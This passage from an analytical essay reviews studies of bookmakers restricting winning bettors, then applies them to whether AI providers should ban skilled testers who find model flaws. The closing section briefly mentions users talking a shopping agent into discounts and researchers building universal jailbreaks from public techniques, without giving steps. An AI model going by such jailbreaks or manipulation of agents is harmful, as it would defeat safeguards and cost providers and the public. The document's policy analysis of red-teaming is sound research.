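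The Massachusetts and British figures are harder to compare. The Massachusetts regulator asked firms how many customers had registered, which may include people who placed one bet and never returned, while the British figure covers active accounts. The British figure also includes closed accounts. Because of these differences, the figures don't show that British bookmakers are seven times as strict.

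### A trial with real money

Kaunitz and colleagues have described their experience as such customers. They assumed that the bookmakers were right on average and looked for any single bookmaker whose odds were too generous compared with the rest, rather than trying to predict soccer results better than the bookmakers.

They subtracted 0.05 from the probability implied by the average odds on a result, to allow for the bookmakers' margin and leave room for a profit. They bet if the best available odds were higher than 1 divided by that reduced probability. For example, average odds of 2.00 imply a probability of 0.50. Subtracting 0.05 leaves 0.45, and 1/0.45 is about 2.22, so they would bet if a bookmaker offered 2.30.

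Kaunitz and colleagues tested this rule in four stages:

- In a simulation on closing odds from 2005 to 2015, it made 3.5 percent on 56,435 bets. Random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3 percent.
- In a second simulation, on odds recorded between five hours and one hour before each match, it made 9.9 percent on 6,994 bets.
- They then checked each recommended bet on the bookmaker's own website without placing it, and would have made 5.5 percent on 407 bets.
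- Finally, from April to September 2016, they bet real money, normally $50 at a time. They made $957.50 on 265 bets, which they report as a return of 8.5 percent.

The real-money result is weak evidence by itself. If every stake had been $50, a profit of $957.50 would be a return of only 7.2 percent, so either some stakes were smaller or the reported figure is wrong. Even with the 407 practice bets included, random betting would have done as well about one time in 11. The simulations are far more convincing statistically, but they assume a bookmaker would have accepted every bet.

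Within months, the bookmakers began to hold some bets for manual inspection and to refuse others or cut their stakes. Betway offered to accept $10.45, Interwetten $11.11 and Sportingbet $1.25. The researchers gave up, partly because they suspected that the bookmakers weren't limiting bets at random, so the remaining bets might have been worse.

The bookmakers had an ordinary commercial reason to restrict the researchers, who bet only when a bookmaker's odds looked too high. The bookmaker would probably have preferred to refuse every one of those bets. The researchers, however, call the restrictions discrimination against successful clients and say they show that the market is rigged.

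The researchers also told a bookmaker little that it couldn't have found out for itself. They worked entirely from published odds, and a bookmaker can compare its own prices with its rivals'. About 30 percent of the odds that their software flagged had already changed by the time they checked the bookmaker's site. A bookmaker could learn more from a customer who has worked out that a team's best striker is injured, but it may limit that customer and the researchers in the same way if both beat the closing odds.

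### Limiting an account instead of closing it

Many bookmakers close accounts. Of the British accounts restricted in 2024, 62 percent had a reduced stake factor and 52 percent were closed. The categories overlap, and the head of the Gambling Commission said a reduced stake factor often comes before closure. Neil Smith, a teacher from Yorkshire, told the BBC's *Banned from the bookies* that bookmakers had closed around 450 of his online accounts.

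One reason to limit a customer's bets rather than close the account is that the bookmaker can keep watching how the customer bets. Rob Davies's Guardian investigation quoted a Paddy Power manual that described some skilled customers as a useful check on the firm's odds. Whelan, citing a book by Ed Miller and Matthew Davidow, describes how bookmakers also keep bets small when they first post odds on an event, so that they can adjust the odds in response to the bets they accept before they have much money at stake.

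A limit also lets a bookmaker restrict a customer only in the markets where she is likely to win. A customer may be expert in tennis but bad at predicting soccer, and a firm could limit her tennis bets while still welcoming the rest. This seems to be uncommon in practice, since fewer than 6 percent of restricted accounts in Britain had limits on specific markets only.

However, the bookmaker learns nothing if the customer stops betting. In the example above, an informed bettor with a stake factor of 1 percent would have to place 100 bets to make £32. Few people with her skills would bother, especially if they could bet with another firm. Kaunitz and colleagues stopped when their limits became too low. One bookmaker would let Smith stake only 10 pence on a horse. The holders of almost 60 percent of British accounts with reduced stake factors could bet no more than a tenth of the stake they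 wanted, and the lowest limits are probably little different from a ban.

A bookmaker also has to act on what it sees, and it may restrict a customer instead of changing its odds. Andi Peters, a former partner in an accountancy firm, told the Racing Post that a bookmaker would offer odds of 10-1 on the golfer Rory McIlroy to win a major tournament but would refuse Peters's bet, while accepting the same bet from his wife or son. If the bookmaker thought the odds were too generous, it could have lowered them for everyone, but refusing Peters protected it only from him. This is only Peters's account, and the bookmaker may have restricted him without any view about McIlroy. Finding out whether limits leave wrong prices in place for longer would require data on odds.

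### Profiting from customers' mistakes

Bookmakers sometimes set wrong odds by mistake, but Levitt (2004) argued in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* that they also do it on purpose. If most customers like to bet on favorites, a bookmaker can offer slightly worse odds on favorites and still take most of the money on them.

An earlier version, Levitt's *How Do Markets Function?* (2002), describes the evidence in detail. Levitt studied 19,770 picks that 285 people made in an online bookmaker's contest during the 2001–02 American football season. They picked teams against a point spread, a handicap meant to give both sides about an equal chance. If a team is favored by three points, a bet on it wins only if the team wins by more than three. An ordinary bettor at such a bookmaker risks $110 to win $100, so she must win 52.4 percent of her bets to break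 even.

About 61 percent of the picks were for favorites. When the favorite was playing away from home, it drew 68 percent of the picks, but those picks won only 47.8 percent of the time. Levitt calculated that skewing the spreads this way raised the bookmaker's expected gross profit from $5 to about $6.16 per bet, an increase of 23 percent. Customers kept favoring visiting favorites even though, over 21 seasons and almost 5,000 games, those teams had beaten the spread only 46.7 percent of the time. Someone who always bet against them would have made a small profit.

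Levitt found little sign that anyone in the contest could beat the bookmaker consistently. The contestants' scores looked like the results of coin tosses, and those who had done well were no more likely than others to do well later. If skilled customers are this rare, the case for restricting them may seem weaker.

But a contest of this size could easily miss them. A bettor good enough to win 56 percent of her picks would get about 48 of 85 right on average, and roughly one in seven people guessing at random would do at least as well. If the contestants were like customers in Massachusetts, bookmakers would have limited the accounts of only about two of the 285. The contest also counted every pick equally, whereas in real betting an informed bettor can stake a hundred times as much as an ordinary one. Levitt acknowledged that his conclusions might be wrong if bettors with large bankrolls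 were systematically betting the other way.

He also explained why even a few skilled bettors matter. The further a bookmaker moves its odds from the true chances, the more it earns from biased customers, but the more it loses to anyone who notices. It can avoid part of this trade-off if it can tell the two groups apart. Strumpf's *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* found that the larger illegal operations in his study offered different prices to customers with different betting patterns. A legal online bookmaker can get much the same result by showing everyone the same odds and limiting how much informed bettors can stake. It can then skew its odds further than if it had to accept everyone's bets.

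This complicates the idea that a winning customer has exposed an error. The bookmaker learns something useful from her bet only if it set the wrong odds by mistake. If it set them deliberately, it has no reason to correct them.

### The bookmakers' defense

Bookmakers told the BBC that they limit a minority of customers so that good odds are available to everyone. The worked example partly supports this. When informed bettors placed 20 percent of the money and the bookmaker couldn't limit them, it had to raise ordinary customers' losses from 5 percent to just over 7 percent to protect its profit.

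The size of the effect depends on how much of the money informed bettors would stake if bookmakers didn't limit them. If they staked only 2 percent, ordinary customers' losses would rise from 5 percent to about 5.2 percent, which few would notice. The Massachusetts figure of 0.64 percent of accounts doesn't show what that share would be, because bookmakers had already limited those customers, and a few professionals could account for a much larger share of the money than of the accounts.

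Gouker told the Massachusetts commission that firms would probably offer fewer markets, worse odds and fewer promotions if they couldn't limit customers. He compared this to Illinois, where some firms added a surcharge and others set a minimum bet after the state introduced a tax on each bet. Dorson reports that Gouker conceded the comparison was inexact. A tax on each bet raises a bookmaker's costs whoever places the bet, while a ban on limits would cost it money only on customers it wanted to limit.

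The defense also assumes that bookmakers pass their savings on to ordinary customers. Competition might force them to, but Levitt was puzzled by how little bookmakers competed on price. Almost all of them charged the same 10 percent commission on losing bets, while a website that matched customers with each other charged less than 1 percent. His evidence is more than twenty years old and comes from one country. But under his account of skewed odds, bookmakers have another motive for limits that doesn't benefit ordinary customers. With fewer informed bettors to worry about, a bookmaker can offer worse terms on the teams its other customers like.

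Bookmakers have a stronger argument for restricting customers who coordinate their bets. Suppose 20 members of a syndicate each bet £500 at 1.90 on a side with a 56 percent chance, all within a few seconds. The bookmaker loses £640 on average, and it learns almost nothing from the last 19 bets that it couldn't have learned from the first. A normal maximum bet doesn't prevent this, because each member stays within it. Individual stake factors can prevent it if the bookmaker has already identified the members. The bookmaker could also set a low maximum for everyone until it is confident of its odds, as Whelan says bookmakers do when they first post them. This would work even against a syndicate it had never seen.

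## What happens to betting prices when winners are shut out

A bookmaker that limits an informed bettor loses less money to her, but its odds may stay wrong for longer. How much this matters depends partly on other firms, because a bettor limited by one bookmaker can often bet with another. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparing firms that restrict winners with firms that accept them.

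### Two ways to run a bookmaker

*New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets* (Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues, 2018) divides bookmakers into two types. A position-taking bookmaker changes its odds rarely and restricts informed bettors. It may lose heavily on one match but expects to profit over the season because most of its customers know less than it does. A book-balancing bookmaker accepts informed bettors and moves its odds in response to their bets, aiming to earn about the same amount whatever the result.

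Suppose a book-balancing bookmaker offers odds of 1.95 on each player in a tennis match, and an informed bettor stakes £1,000 on Ann to beat Beth:

1. The bookmaker cuts the odds on Ann to 1.90 and raises the odds on Beth to 2.00.
2. The better price attracts other customers to Beth, and they stake £975 on her.
3. The bookmaker has taken in £1,975 and will pay out £1,950 whoever wins, so it keeps £25.

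If customers had split the same money equally between the players at the original odds, the bookmaker would have kept £49. The informed bettor cost it about half that profit but left it with no risk. Most of her gain came from the other customers. If Ann's true chance of winning was 55 percent, then on average the informed bettor made £72.50 and the people who backed Beth lost £97.50.

Pinnacle, a large online bookmaker, explains its "Winners Welcome" policy by saying, "We need sharp players to help tighten our odds." ("Sharp" is betting slang for skilled.) This is advertising, but it is consistent with how often such firms change their odds. Grant and colleagues recorded the odds of SBOBet, a book-balancing firm with mostly Asian customers, and Ladbrokes, a position-taking British one, at nine points in the 24 hours before each of 2,132 soccer matches. SBOBet's odds had changed since the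 previous check 77 percent of the time, while Ladbrokes' had changed 12.4 percent of the time, which is less than once per match.

### The gaps between their prices

Arbitrage becomes possible when the two types of bookmaker offer different enough odds on the same match. Grant and colleagues looked for arbitrage in six European leagues during the 2012–13 season. Their program requested odds from all the bookmakers at once, within two hours of kickoff, and discarded any that took more than 30 seconds to arrive. It then calculated whether some combination of bets would guarantee a profit.

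It found such a combination in 545 of the 2,132 matches, or 25.6 percent. The average profit was 1.38 percent, so someone who split £1,000 between the two bets on each of these matches would have made about £7,500 over the season. In 84 percent of these matches, the best odds on the favorite came from one type of bookmaker and the best odds on the outsider from the other.

Grant and colleagues then asked which firms would have lost the money. They simulated staking less on outsiders, so that a few lucky wins at long odds couldn't dominate the result. Bets with position-taking bookmakers made 4 cents per dollar, while bets with book-balancing bookmakers lost 4.7 cents, about what a random bet with those firms would lose. So when the two types disagreed by enough to allow arbitrage, the position-taking firm usually had the wrong odds.

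An earlier study by Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch (2013), which Grant and colleagues summarize, found a similar pattern in 12,782 matches over seven seasons. Among position-taking bookmakers alone, arbitrage was possible in only 0.8 percent of matches. Including Betfair, an exchange where customers bet against each other, raised the figure to 19.2 percent, and nearly all the profit came at the bookmakers' expense.

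The 0.8 percent figure doesn't mean that the bookmakers' odds were accurate, because there is nothing to arbitrage if every firm makes the same mistake. The 19.2 percent figure is also less certain than it looks. The bookmakers' odds had no time stamps, so some of the prices may never have been available at the same moment, and the exchange prices came from up to two days before kickoff, when bettors could stake very little.

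Grant and colleagues fixed the timing problem, but their results still depend heavily on one firm. Stan James, a British bookmaker that often posted unusually generous odds, was part of most of the combinations, and removing it cuts the number of matches with arbitrage from 545 to 287. They also didn't try to place the bets. They conclude from bookmakers' emails to limited customers, press reports and a survey of closed accounts that restrictions would generally have prevented bettors from taking these profits. That conclusion is easy to believe, because bookmakers limited Kaunitz and colleagues within months.

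It is harder to say whether the restrictions caused the wrong odds. Grant and colleagues suggest that position-taking firms may post generous odds on popular teams to attract customers, because they can turn away anyone who bets only on those offers. Such odds would be deliberate, like the skewed ones that Levitt described. Or the firm may have been slow to update its odds, in which case it could have learned from an informed bettor. Both explanations predict the same gap in prices, and both are probably true some of the time.

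### Are the open firms more accurate?

Grant and colleagues also compared the odds with the results of 6,396 matches over three seasons. They scored each bookmaker with McFadden's pseudo-R², a measure that is 0 if the odds give no information about who will win and 1 if they predict every result with certainty. The last column of the table shows how often each bookmaker's odds were part of an arbitrage combination in the smaller sample.

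| Bookmaker | Type | Accuracy score | Appearances in arbitrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladbrokes | Position-taking | 0.1085 | 237 |
| William Hill | Position-taking | 0.1101 | 59 |
| Bet365 | Position-taking | 0.1106 | 65 |
| Stan James | Position-taking | Not scored | 452 |
| SBOBet | Book-balancing | 0.1106 | 248 |
| 188Bet | Book-balancing | 0.1113 | 262 |
| Pinnacle | Book-balancing | 0.1114 | 463 |

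The book-balancing firms' odds were slightly more accurate on average. After a correction for consistent bias, Pinnacle's odds gave the actual result a probability of 37.7 percent (a geometric average), compared with 37.6 percent for Ladbrokes. Treating a home win, a draw and an away win as equally likely would score 33.3 percent. Grant and colleagues say that even a small increase in the score is likely to matter economically, which is plausible for a professional who bets on thousands of matches. But a firm that restricts winners can evidently set odds nearly as accurate as those of a firm that doesn't.

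Bet365 restricted winners, yet its odds were as accurate as SBOBet's, which counts against the idea that excluding winners makes odds inaccurate. Bet365 may have been watching the book-balancing firms, since it followed their odds more closely than the other position-taking firms did.

### Two markets for the same matches

*Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) used a much larger sample, of 84,230 matches in 22 European leagues between 2011 and 2022. It compared two betting markets. In the traditional market, customers bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, and most of the business goes to bookmakers that restrict winners. In the Asian handicap market, bets are settled after subtracting a handicap from the stronger team's score. If Manchester City has a two-goal handicap against Everton and wins by one, a bet on Everton wins. Bookmakers that accept informed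 bettors dominate this market.

The traditional odds were biased against people who bet on outsiders, a pattern economists call favorite-longshot bias. Bets with about a 14 percent chance of winning, according to the odds, lost 17 percent of the money staked, while those with about a 63 percent chance lost only 2 percent. A customer who bet the same amount on every outcome lost 7.8 percent, more than the 6.5 percent predicted by the standard calculation from the odds.

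The handicap odds showed no such bias. Customers lost an average of 3.6 percent, in line with the odds. The two markets differed even on bets with similar odds. Among bets rated at about a 26 percent chance, customers lost 9.4 percent in the traditional market and 3.5 percent in the handicap market. The handicap market has few extreme outsiders, because handicaps make matches more even, but that doesn't explain the difference.

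This is good evidence that the more open market had fairer prices, but weaker evidence that openness was the reason. Hegarty and Whelan point out that the two markets probably attract different customers, since people who bet small amounts for fun may like long odds more than professionals do. The handicap market also seems more competitive. High margins on outsiders could survive in the traditional market because no firm bothers to undercut them, even if every firm knows the true chances.

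Grant and colleagues tested the accuracy of different firms' odds on the same traditional bets. Pinnacle's odds had no detectable favorite-longshot bias. SBOBet's had at least as much as Ladbrokes', although SBOBet accepted winners and Ladbrokes didn't. Accepting informed bettors was therefore not enough to remove the bias. SBOBet charged a margin of roughly 2 percent on handicaps and 5 to 6 percent on traditional bets, while Pinnacle charged about 2 percent on both. The bias may depend more on the margin a firm charges on each type of bet than on which bettors it accepts.

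Position-taking bookmakers have also begun to offer handicap bets. According to Hegarty and Whelan, these bookmakers' handicap odds mostly follow those of the open firms, with a higher margin added. So a bookmaker can turn winners away and still post good odds if it can see the odds of a firm that accepts their bets.

### How information reaches firms that turn it away

*New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market* (Bruce, Oikonomidis and colleagues, 2021) studied this kind of following directly. It compared the odds of SBOBet and Ladbrokes on the same 2,132 matches at eight points, from one day before kickoff to one second before.

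Ladbrokes' odds on the favorite moved 1,572 times, typically closing about half the gap with SBOBet's odds at the previous check. For example, if SBOBet was offering 1.90 and Ladbrokes 1.70, Ladbrokes' next price would be about 1.78, slightly below the midpoint of 1.80 because Ladbrokes kept a larger margin. By contrast, SBOBet's final odds had no detectable relationship with Ladbrokes' odds from the day before, once the researchers had allowed for SBOBet's own earlier odds.

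Both firms' odds became more accurate as kickoff approached. SBOBet's score rose from 0.1087 to 0.1123 and Ladbrokes' from 0.1072 to 0.1092, so Ladbrokes' final odds were about as accurate as those SBOBet had offered a day earlier.

Bruce and colleagues argue that informed bettors move SBOBet's odds and that their information then spreads to Ladbrokes. Suppose a bettor learns that a team's goalkeeper is ill. Ladbrokes won't take her bet, so she places it with SBOBet, which shortens its odds on the other team. A trader at Ladbrokes sees the change and moves Ladbrokes' odds part of the way toward SBOBet's. Ladbrokes then benefits from some of her information without paying her.

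The data can't confirm every step of this explanation. Bruce and colleagues had no records of who bet with SBOBet. Both firms might have reacted to the same public news, Ladbrokes more slowly, which would have produced much the same odds. The study also covers only one firm of each type in one season. However, there is other evidence that the information spreads between bookmakers. Hegarty and Whelan report that open bookmakers sell their probability forecasts to the firms that restrict winners, which suggests the forecasts contain information those firms lack.

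The delay still costs some bettors money, because Ladbrokes usually left its odds unchanged between checks. Anyone who bet in the meantime on a side where SBOBet offered better odds got a worse deal. Bruce and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Marshall in which the median arbitrage opportunity in soccer lasted 15.4 minutes, which is a long time for a discrepancy that anyone comparing two bookmakers' sites could see.

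### Betfair's charge on its biggest winners

The studies so far compare firms that differ in many ways besides their treatment of winners. A better test would be to drive the best bettors out of a single market and see how its prices changed. Betfair came close to doing this in 2011.

Betfair normally earns its money from a commission on winnings, and once advertised itself as the place "where winners are welcome". In 2008 it introduced an extra charge on profitable customers, and on June 20, 2011, it raised the rate to as much as 60 percent of future profits for the most successful. The higher charge applied to people who had made more than £250,000, had bet in more than 1,000 markets and had paid less than 40 percent of their profits in commission. Betfair left out any market that had produced more than half of a customer's profit, so that one lucky win wouldn't count. It expected to charge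 about 0.1 percent of its customers.

Brown (2014), in *The Distribution of Information in Speculative Markets*, treated the charge as a natural experiment, meaning an event that the researcher didn't arrange and that changed conditions for one group but not for a similar one. Brown collected Betfair's odds at the start of 11,307 British and Irish horse races in 2011, roughly half of them run before the charge. Because the weather, the season or the number of runners can make some races harder to predict than others, Brown also collected bookmakers' odds on the same races. If the charge had damaged Betfair's odds, they should have become less accurate relative to the bookmakers'.

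| | Accuracy score before the charge | Accuracy score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betfair | 0.1453 | 0.1383 | −0.0070 |
| Bookmakers | 0.1330 | 0.1277 | −0.0054 |

Brown gives these changes as declines of 0.7 and 0.5 percent, but they are percentage points. Relative to its starting level, Betfair's score fell by 4.8 percent and the bookmakers' by 4.0 percent. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, and most of Betfair's decline probably happened because the later races were harder to forecast.

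Several further checks gave the same result. A second measure of accuracy, based on how well the odds separated winners from losers, fell slightly less at Betfair than at the bookmakers. Brown also examined 5,340 races from the following winter and spring, in case the big winners had taken time to leave, and again found almost no difference. On weekends, Betfair's score rose while the bookmakers' fell. This result wasn't significant either, but it fits a theory Brown cites, that ordinary traders put more effort into gathering information once they no longer expect to lose to experts.

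Brown concludes that most of the information in Betfair's odds came from the majority of bettors rather than from a small elite. If that is right, a firm could lose its best bettors and its odds would still be almost as accurate.

In Shin's model, ordinary customers get better odds when there are fewer insiders. Betfair's average odds rose from about 49 to 1 before the charge to 55 to 1 after it, while the bookmakers' average hardly changed. Brown takes this as a sign that some informed bettors had left and that the remaining customers benefited. But horses with almost no chance can have odds of several hundred to 1, and they dominate the average. The median was 14 to 1 in both periods. The improvement therefore seems to have gone mainly to people who bet on long shots, and the odds on a typical bet may not have changed.

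### What the experiment could have missed

A charge is milder than a ban, because even at the top rate a customer who would have made £100 kept about £40, and a bet that was worth making before the charge was usually still worth making after it. Brown had no data on individual accounts, so the only evidence that anyone left is the change in the odds. Some of the big winners probably specialized in other sports and had never influenced racing odds.

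Bettors who left Betfair could use Betdaq, a smaller exchange, and some talked of moving there. If they moved and Betdaq's prices became more accurate, other people could have profited by betting on the difference between the two exchanges, which would have pulled Betfair's odds closer to Betdaq's. Brown accepts that this must have happened to some extent but thinks that commissions and fast-moving prices limited it.

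The bookmakers are also an imperfect control group because many of them watch Betfair. If they copied its odds, any loss of accuracy at Betfair would have lowered both scores together. Both scores did fall, so the comparison could have hidden the harm. The bookmakers' odds were less accurate than Betfair's throughout, so they were clearly not simple copies, but even partial copying would shrink the measured effect.

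Finding no significant effect also doesn't show that there was none, because race results are noisy and even eleven thousand races leave considerable uncertainty. When Brown calculated a separate score for each day, the 95 percent confidence interval for Betfair's average was 0.145 to 0.162 before the charge and 0.138 to 0.155 after it. A rough calculation from the published intervals can't rule out a loss of about an eighth of Betfair's forecasting power, though it overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two markets' scores as independent when both sets of forecasts covered the same races.

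Finally, Brown measured the odds at the moment each race began, when thousands of people had had all day to correct a mistake. If the missing experts used to correct it at ten in the morning and other bettors now took until two in the afternoon, the final odds would be just as accurate, but a customer who bet at noon would now be betting at the mistaken odds.

None of these objections shows that the charge did harm, but they narrow the finding. A heavy charge on the top 0.1 percent of one exchange's customers, who could still bet there and elsewhere, did no detectable damage to the exchange's final racing odds.

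### Betfair since the charge, and Kalshi

Later work suggests that Betfair's prices have remained accurate. Brown and Yang (2016), in *The Role of Speculative Trade in Market Efficiency*, studied more than 60 million trades on 9,562 British races in 2013 and 2014. They compared horses with nearly identical odds to see whether the more heavily traded ones did better. In betting before the race, the more heavily traded horse was 6.2 percent more likely to win than its match but 1.1 percent less likely to place. In betting during the race, it was 9.3 percent more likely to win and 18.9 percent more likely to place. Betfair traders evidently still knew things that the odds did not yet reflect, though much of what they knew during a race would have been obvious to everyone seconds later.

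Whelan (2026), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, tested Betfair's final odds before kickoff on 200,622 soccer matches from 2022 to 2024 and found no bias. Outcomes given a 30 percent chance happened about 30 percent of the time. Unbiased odds are not necessarily accurate, since a forecaster who gave every home team the average home team's chance of winning would be unbiased but nearly useless. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that charging winners ruins a market.

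Betfair still charges big winners, and now takes 20 percent of net profits above £25,000 a year and 40 percent above £100,000. Its competitors have no such charge, yet Betfair handles about 90 percent of exchange betting. Whelan explains that many successful gamblers stay because Betfair has more markets and other customers who will accept large bets. They apparently lose less to the charge than they would by moving. An outright ban would remove the choice to stay, which is the main reason to be careful about using Betfair to predict a ban's effects.

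Whelan's data also show that prices on an exchange can be badly wrong even when nobody excludes winners. Late in a match, people who accepted offers on the least likely outcomes lost around 70 percent of their stakes. Whelan suggests they overestimated the chance of a comeback, perhaps because they were excited and had little time to think. Other customers could make a small profit by betting on strong favorites in the second half.

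Prediction markets, on which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have a similarly mixed record. Whelan cites research showing that an early one at the University of Iowa forecast vote shares in the 1988 US presidential election better than the polls did. Kalshi, which began trading in 2021, has done less well. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan found that buyers of its low-priced contracts, which are like bets on outsiders, lost heavily, according to a summary in Whelan's *Research on Economics of Sports Betting*. An open market lets informed people correct a price, but whether they do depends on how many of them trade and whether the error is big enough to be worth their time.

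### If every firm excluded winners

When one bookmaker excludes winners, the rest of the market seems to keep functioning. The bookmaker's own odds adjust more slowly and are, on average, slightly less accurate. Its customers get worse prices as a result, though much of the difference is a higher margin. The informed bettors go elsewhere and move the odds there, and the bookmaker that excluded them can copy those odds.

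This arrangement costs the copying bookmaker little, which gives other firms a reason to adopt it. Grant and colleagues instead expected bettors to become more sophisticated and position-taking firms to lose business until they adopted the book-balancing model. That has been slow to happen, at least in Britain, and the Racing Post's surveys suggest that restrictions have become more common.

Open firms also depend on ordinary customers. In the tennis example, the bookmaker could cover the informed bettor's winnings only because other people put £975 on Beth. If position-taking bookmakers attract most of those people with advertising and free bets, an open firm has fewer of them to cover what the experts win. Whelan's list of papers includes a 2025 model of sports betting in which even a very small share of insiders makes the market collapse. Real book-balancing firms have survived, partly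 by limiting how much anyone can bet at a given price before the odds move. According to Bruce and colleagues, SBOBet also has the support of a pyramid of local bookmakers beneath it, which collect small bets from the public and pass on the risk.

No study has covered a market in which every firm shut out informed bettors. Ladbrokes could look at SBOBet's odds, and British racing bookmakers could look at Betfair's. Even the bettors Betfair charged could stay or move to Betdaq. The data therefore can't show how accurate position-taking firms' odds would be if they couldn't copy a firm that accepted informed bettors.

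The firms would still employ analysts and read the news, and they could learn from the small bets they allow limited customers to place. Bets from ordinary customers would help too if Brown is right that they hold most of the information, at least at firms that moved their odds in response. But a mistake that all the firms shared could last much longer. It would also be harder to notice, because the firms' odds would agree and arbitrage would almost disappear, as it did when Franck and colleagues looked only at position-taking bookmakers. To find it, someone would have to compare the odds with the results of thousands of matches.

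Researchers might get closer to an answer by studying minor leagues that no open bookmaker or exchange covers. They would need to separate the effect of excluding winners from the effect of obscurity, since fewer people know anything about a third-division match. They could, for example, follow a league as an open firm starts or stops offering bets on it, and check whether the odds at firms that restrict winners become more or less accurate.

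## How far the betting evidence applies to AI errors

A bookmaker that turns away an informed bettor can still copy the odds of a firm that accepts her. An AI provider has no published odds to copy, so banning a skilled tester might do more damage than the betting data suggest. The case against restricting her rests on four premises:

1. The user finds flaws that nobody else would soon find.
2. If the provider restricts the user, it loses what that user would have found.
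3. The provider would have acted on the information.
4. The resulting delay does more harm than the restriction prevents.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. For example, banning a skilled tester would not delay any fixes if the provider would have ignored her reports anyway.

### How long the next finder takes

Suppose a model has one flaw and n people are looking for it. Each works independently and finds it at a steady rate of 1 percent a day, so one person alone would take 100 days on average. Whoever finds it first reports it, and the provider fixes it at once. The average wait for a fix is then 100/n days. Banning one person raises it to 100/(n − 1) days, an increase of 100/(n(n − 1)) days.

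Until the provider fixes it, the flaw costs the public $500 a day. The provider bears 5 percent of this, or $25 a day, perhaps in lost customers. The user costs the provider $2,000, perhaps by talking its shopping agent into discounts. None of these numbers comes from data, but they show how much depends on the number of finders:

| People looking | Days added by banning one | Cost of the delay to the public | Provider's share |
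|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | $25,000 | $1,250 |
| 3 | 16.7 | $8,333 | $417 |
| 5 | 5 | $2,500 | $125 |
| 6 | 3.3 | $1,667 | $83 |
| 51 | 0.04 | $20 | $1 |

With two finders, the provider saves $2,000 by banning one and loses only $1,250 from the delay, so it bans the user, but the public loses $25,000. With 51 finders, the ban adds less than an hour to the delay and costs the public about $20, so it is justified. The ban is justified only when there are at least six finders, but the provider bans the user in every row of the table.

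The provider can get this wrong without a bad motive, because it bears the full cost of keeping the user but only 5 percent of the flaw's cost. If it bore more than 8 percent of the flaw's cost, it would keep the user when there were only two finders.

Counting the whole $2,000 as a loss to the public favors the provider. A customer who talks a shop into selling below cost gains much of what the shop loses. The shop may recover some of the money by charging honest customers more, but that also mostly transfers money rather than destroying it. The smaller the public's actual loss, the more finders there must be before a ban is justified.

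The model also covers only one flaw, but the users at issue find flaws repeatedly. If the same $2,000 bought a user's help with two such flaws, banning one of two finders would cost the provider $2,500, so the provider would do better to keep both.

If every repair takes 60 days, the flaw lasts 60 days longer with or without the ban, so the repair time doesn't change the ban's effect on how long the flaw lasts.

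### When the finders aren't alike

The assumption of equal skill is the least realistic. Suppose the banned user has a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw each day, while each of the other 50 people has only a 0.02 percent chance. Together the 50 are worth one skilled finder, so the ban raises the average time to find the flaw from about 50 days to about 100. The effect of a ban depends on the user's share of the total finding rate, so a provider that only counted its testers would underestimate the delay.

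Betfair seems closer to the case where many people can usefully find errors, since Brown found no detectable harm to its odds after a heavy charge on its biggest winners. AI testing could be similar for some flaws but not others.

The finders may also search in the same way. Linux, an open-source operating system, now gets many reports from people who use AI to look for security bugs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page asks reporters to treat any bug they find with AI's help as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. Losing any one researcher would have almost no effect on whether bugs like these are found.

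When most users search for errors in similar ways, each of them is easier to replace, but the few who use other methods are much harder to replace. Fifty people with the same tool may find no more than one of them would alone. If the tool can't detect a particular flaw, somebody who tests by hand may be the only person likely to find it. Banning her would then leave the flaw in place until somebody else tried a new method.

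In The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Christopher Robinson, a security architect at the Open Source Security Foundation, said that about 30 percent of reported Linux security bugs are duplicates. If 30 of every 100 reports repeat another one, the 100 reports cover 70 different bugs, and at least 40 of those have only one reporter. This suggests that duplication is common but far from universal. It doesn't prove that the 40 would have stayed hidden without those reporters, because a second person has little reason to report a bug that somebody has already fixed.

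Commercial AI models are harder to search than Linux because outsiders can't read their inner workings and usually need an account. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave described building large numbers of universal jailbreaks from simple, public techniques, so other people could presumably build many of the same ones.

Finally, the model assumes that everyone reports the flaws they find. Banning a user who exploits a flaw without reporting it adds no delay, unless the provider would have spotted the flaw by watching him. A user who does report is worth more when few others do. If each of two people has a 0.5 percent chance per day of finding and reporting the flaw, instead of 1 percent, banning one raises the average wait from 100 days to 200. The provider's share of the resulting cost is then $2,500, which is more than the user costs it.

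### What the provider loses with the user

After a ban, the provider can still read the user's old conversations and fix any flaws they reveal. It loses the chance to learn about the flaws the user would have found next, though perhaps not all of them, because a determined user can open another account or ask a colleague to run the test.

The betting evidence applies poorly to AI errors. Ladbrokes could turn an informed bettor away and still see her information in SBOBet's odds, because both firms were pricing the same match. AI companies sell different models, so a tester who moves to another company starts finding flaws in that company's model. The first company learns from her only if its own model shares the flaw, as happens when models have correlated errors, and if it hears about her finding. A banned tester's knowledge is therefore less likely than a banned bettor's to reach the company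 that banned her.

A ban can also silence people who keep their accounts. Longpre and colleagues reported that many researchers watch what happens to the first person to try something. In the example with 51 finders, suppose that banning one scares off 25 of the other 50. The average wait rises from about two days to four, and the ban costs the public about $1,020 instead of $20, which is still less than the $2,000 it saves. But if the ban scares off more than two-thirds of the others, the delay costs more than the ban saves. Nobody has measured how many testers a ban deters, so a provider can't tell whether it would scare off that many.

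### From finding a flaw to fixing it

A bookmaker can correct its odds without understanding why they were wrong. If a customer with a good record backs Beth at 2.50, the bookmaker can cut the price to 2.40 within seconds and wait for the next bet. A model has no single number that an engineer can adjust in this way.

Before an AI error can be fixed, somebody has to work out what failed. Longpre and colleagues note that when a commercial system withholds an answer, outside researchers often can't tell whether a filter blocked the request, the model declined it or the user interface cut off the reply. The provider can inspect its own system, but it still has to learn which other prompts cause the same failure and whether a repair would make the model worse at something else. A tester who can explain how she found the flaw may save the provider much of this work. That is a reason to keep her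 that has no real equivalent in betting.

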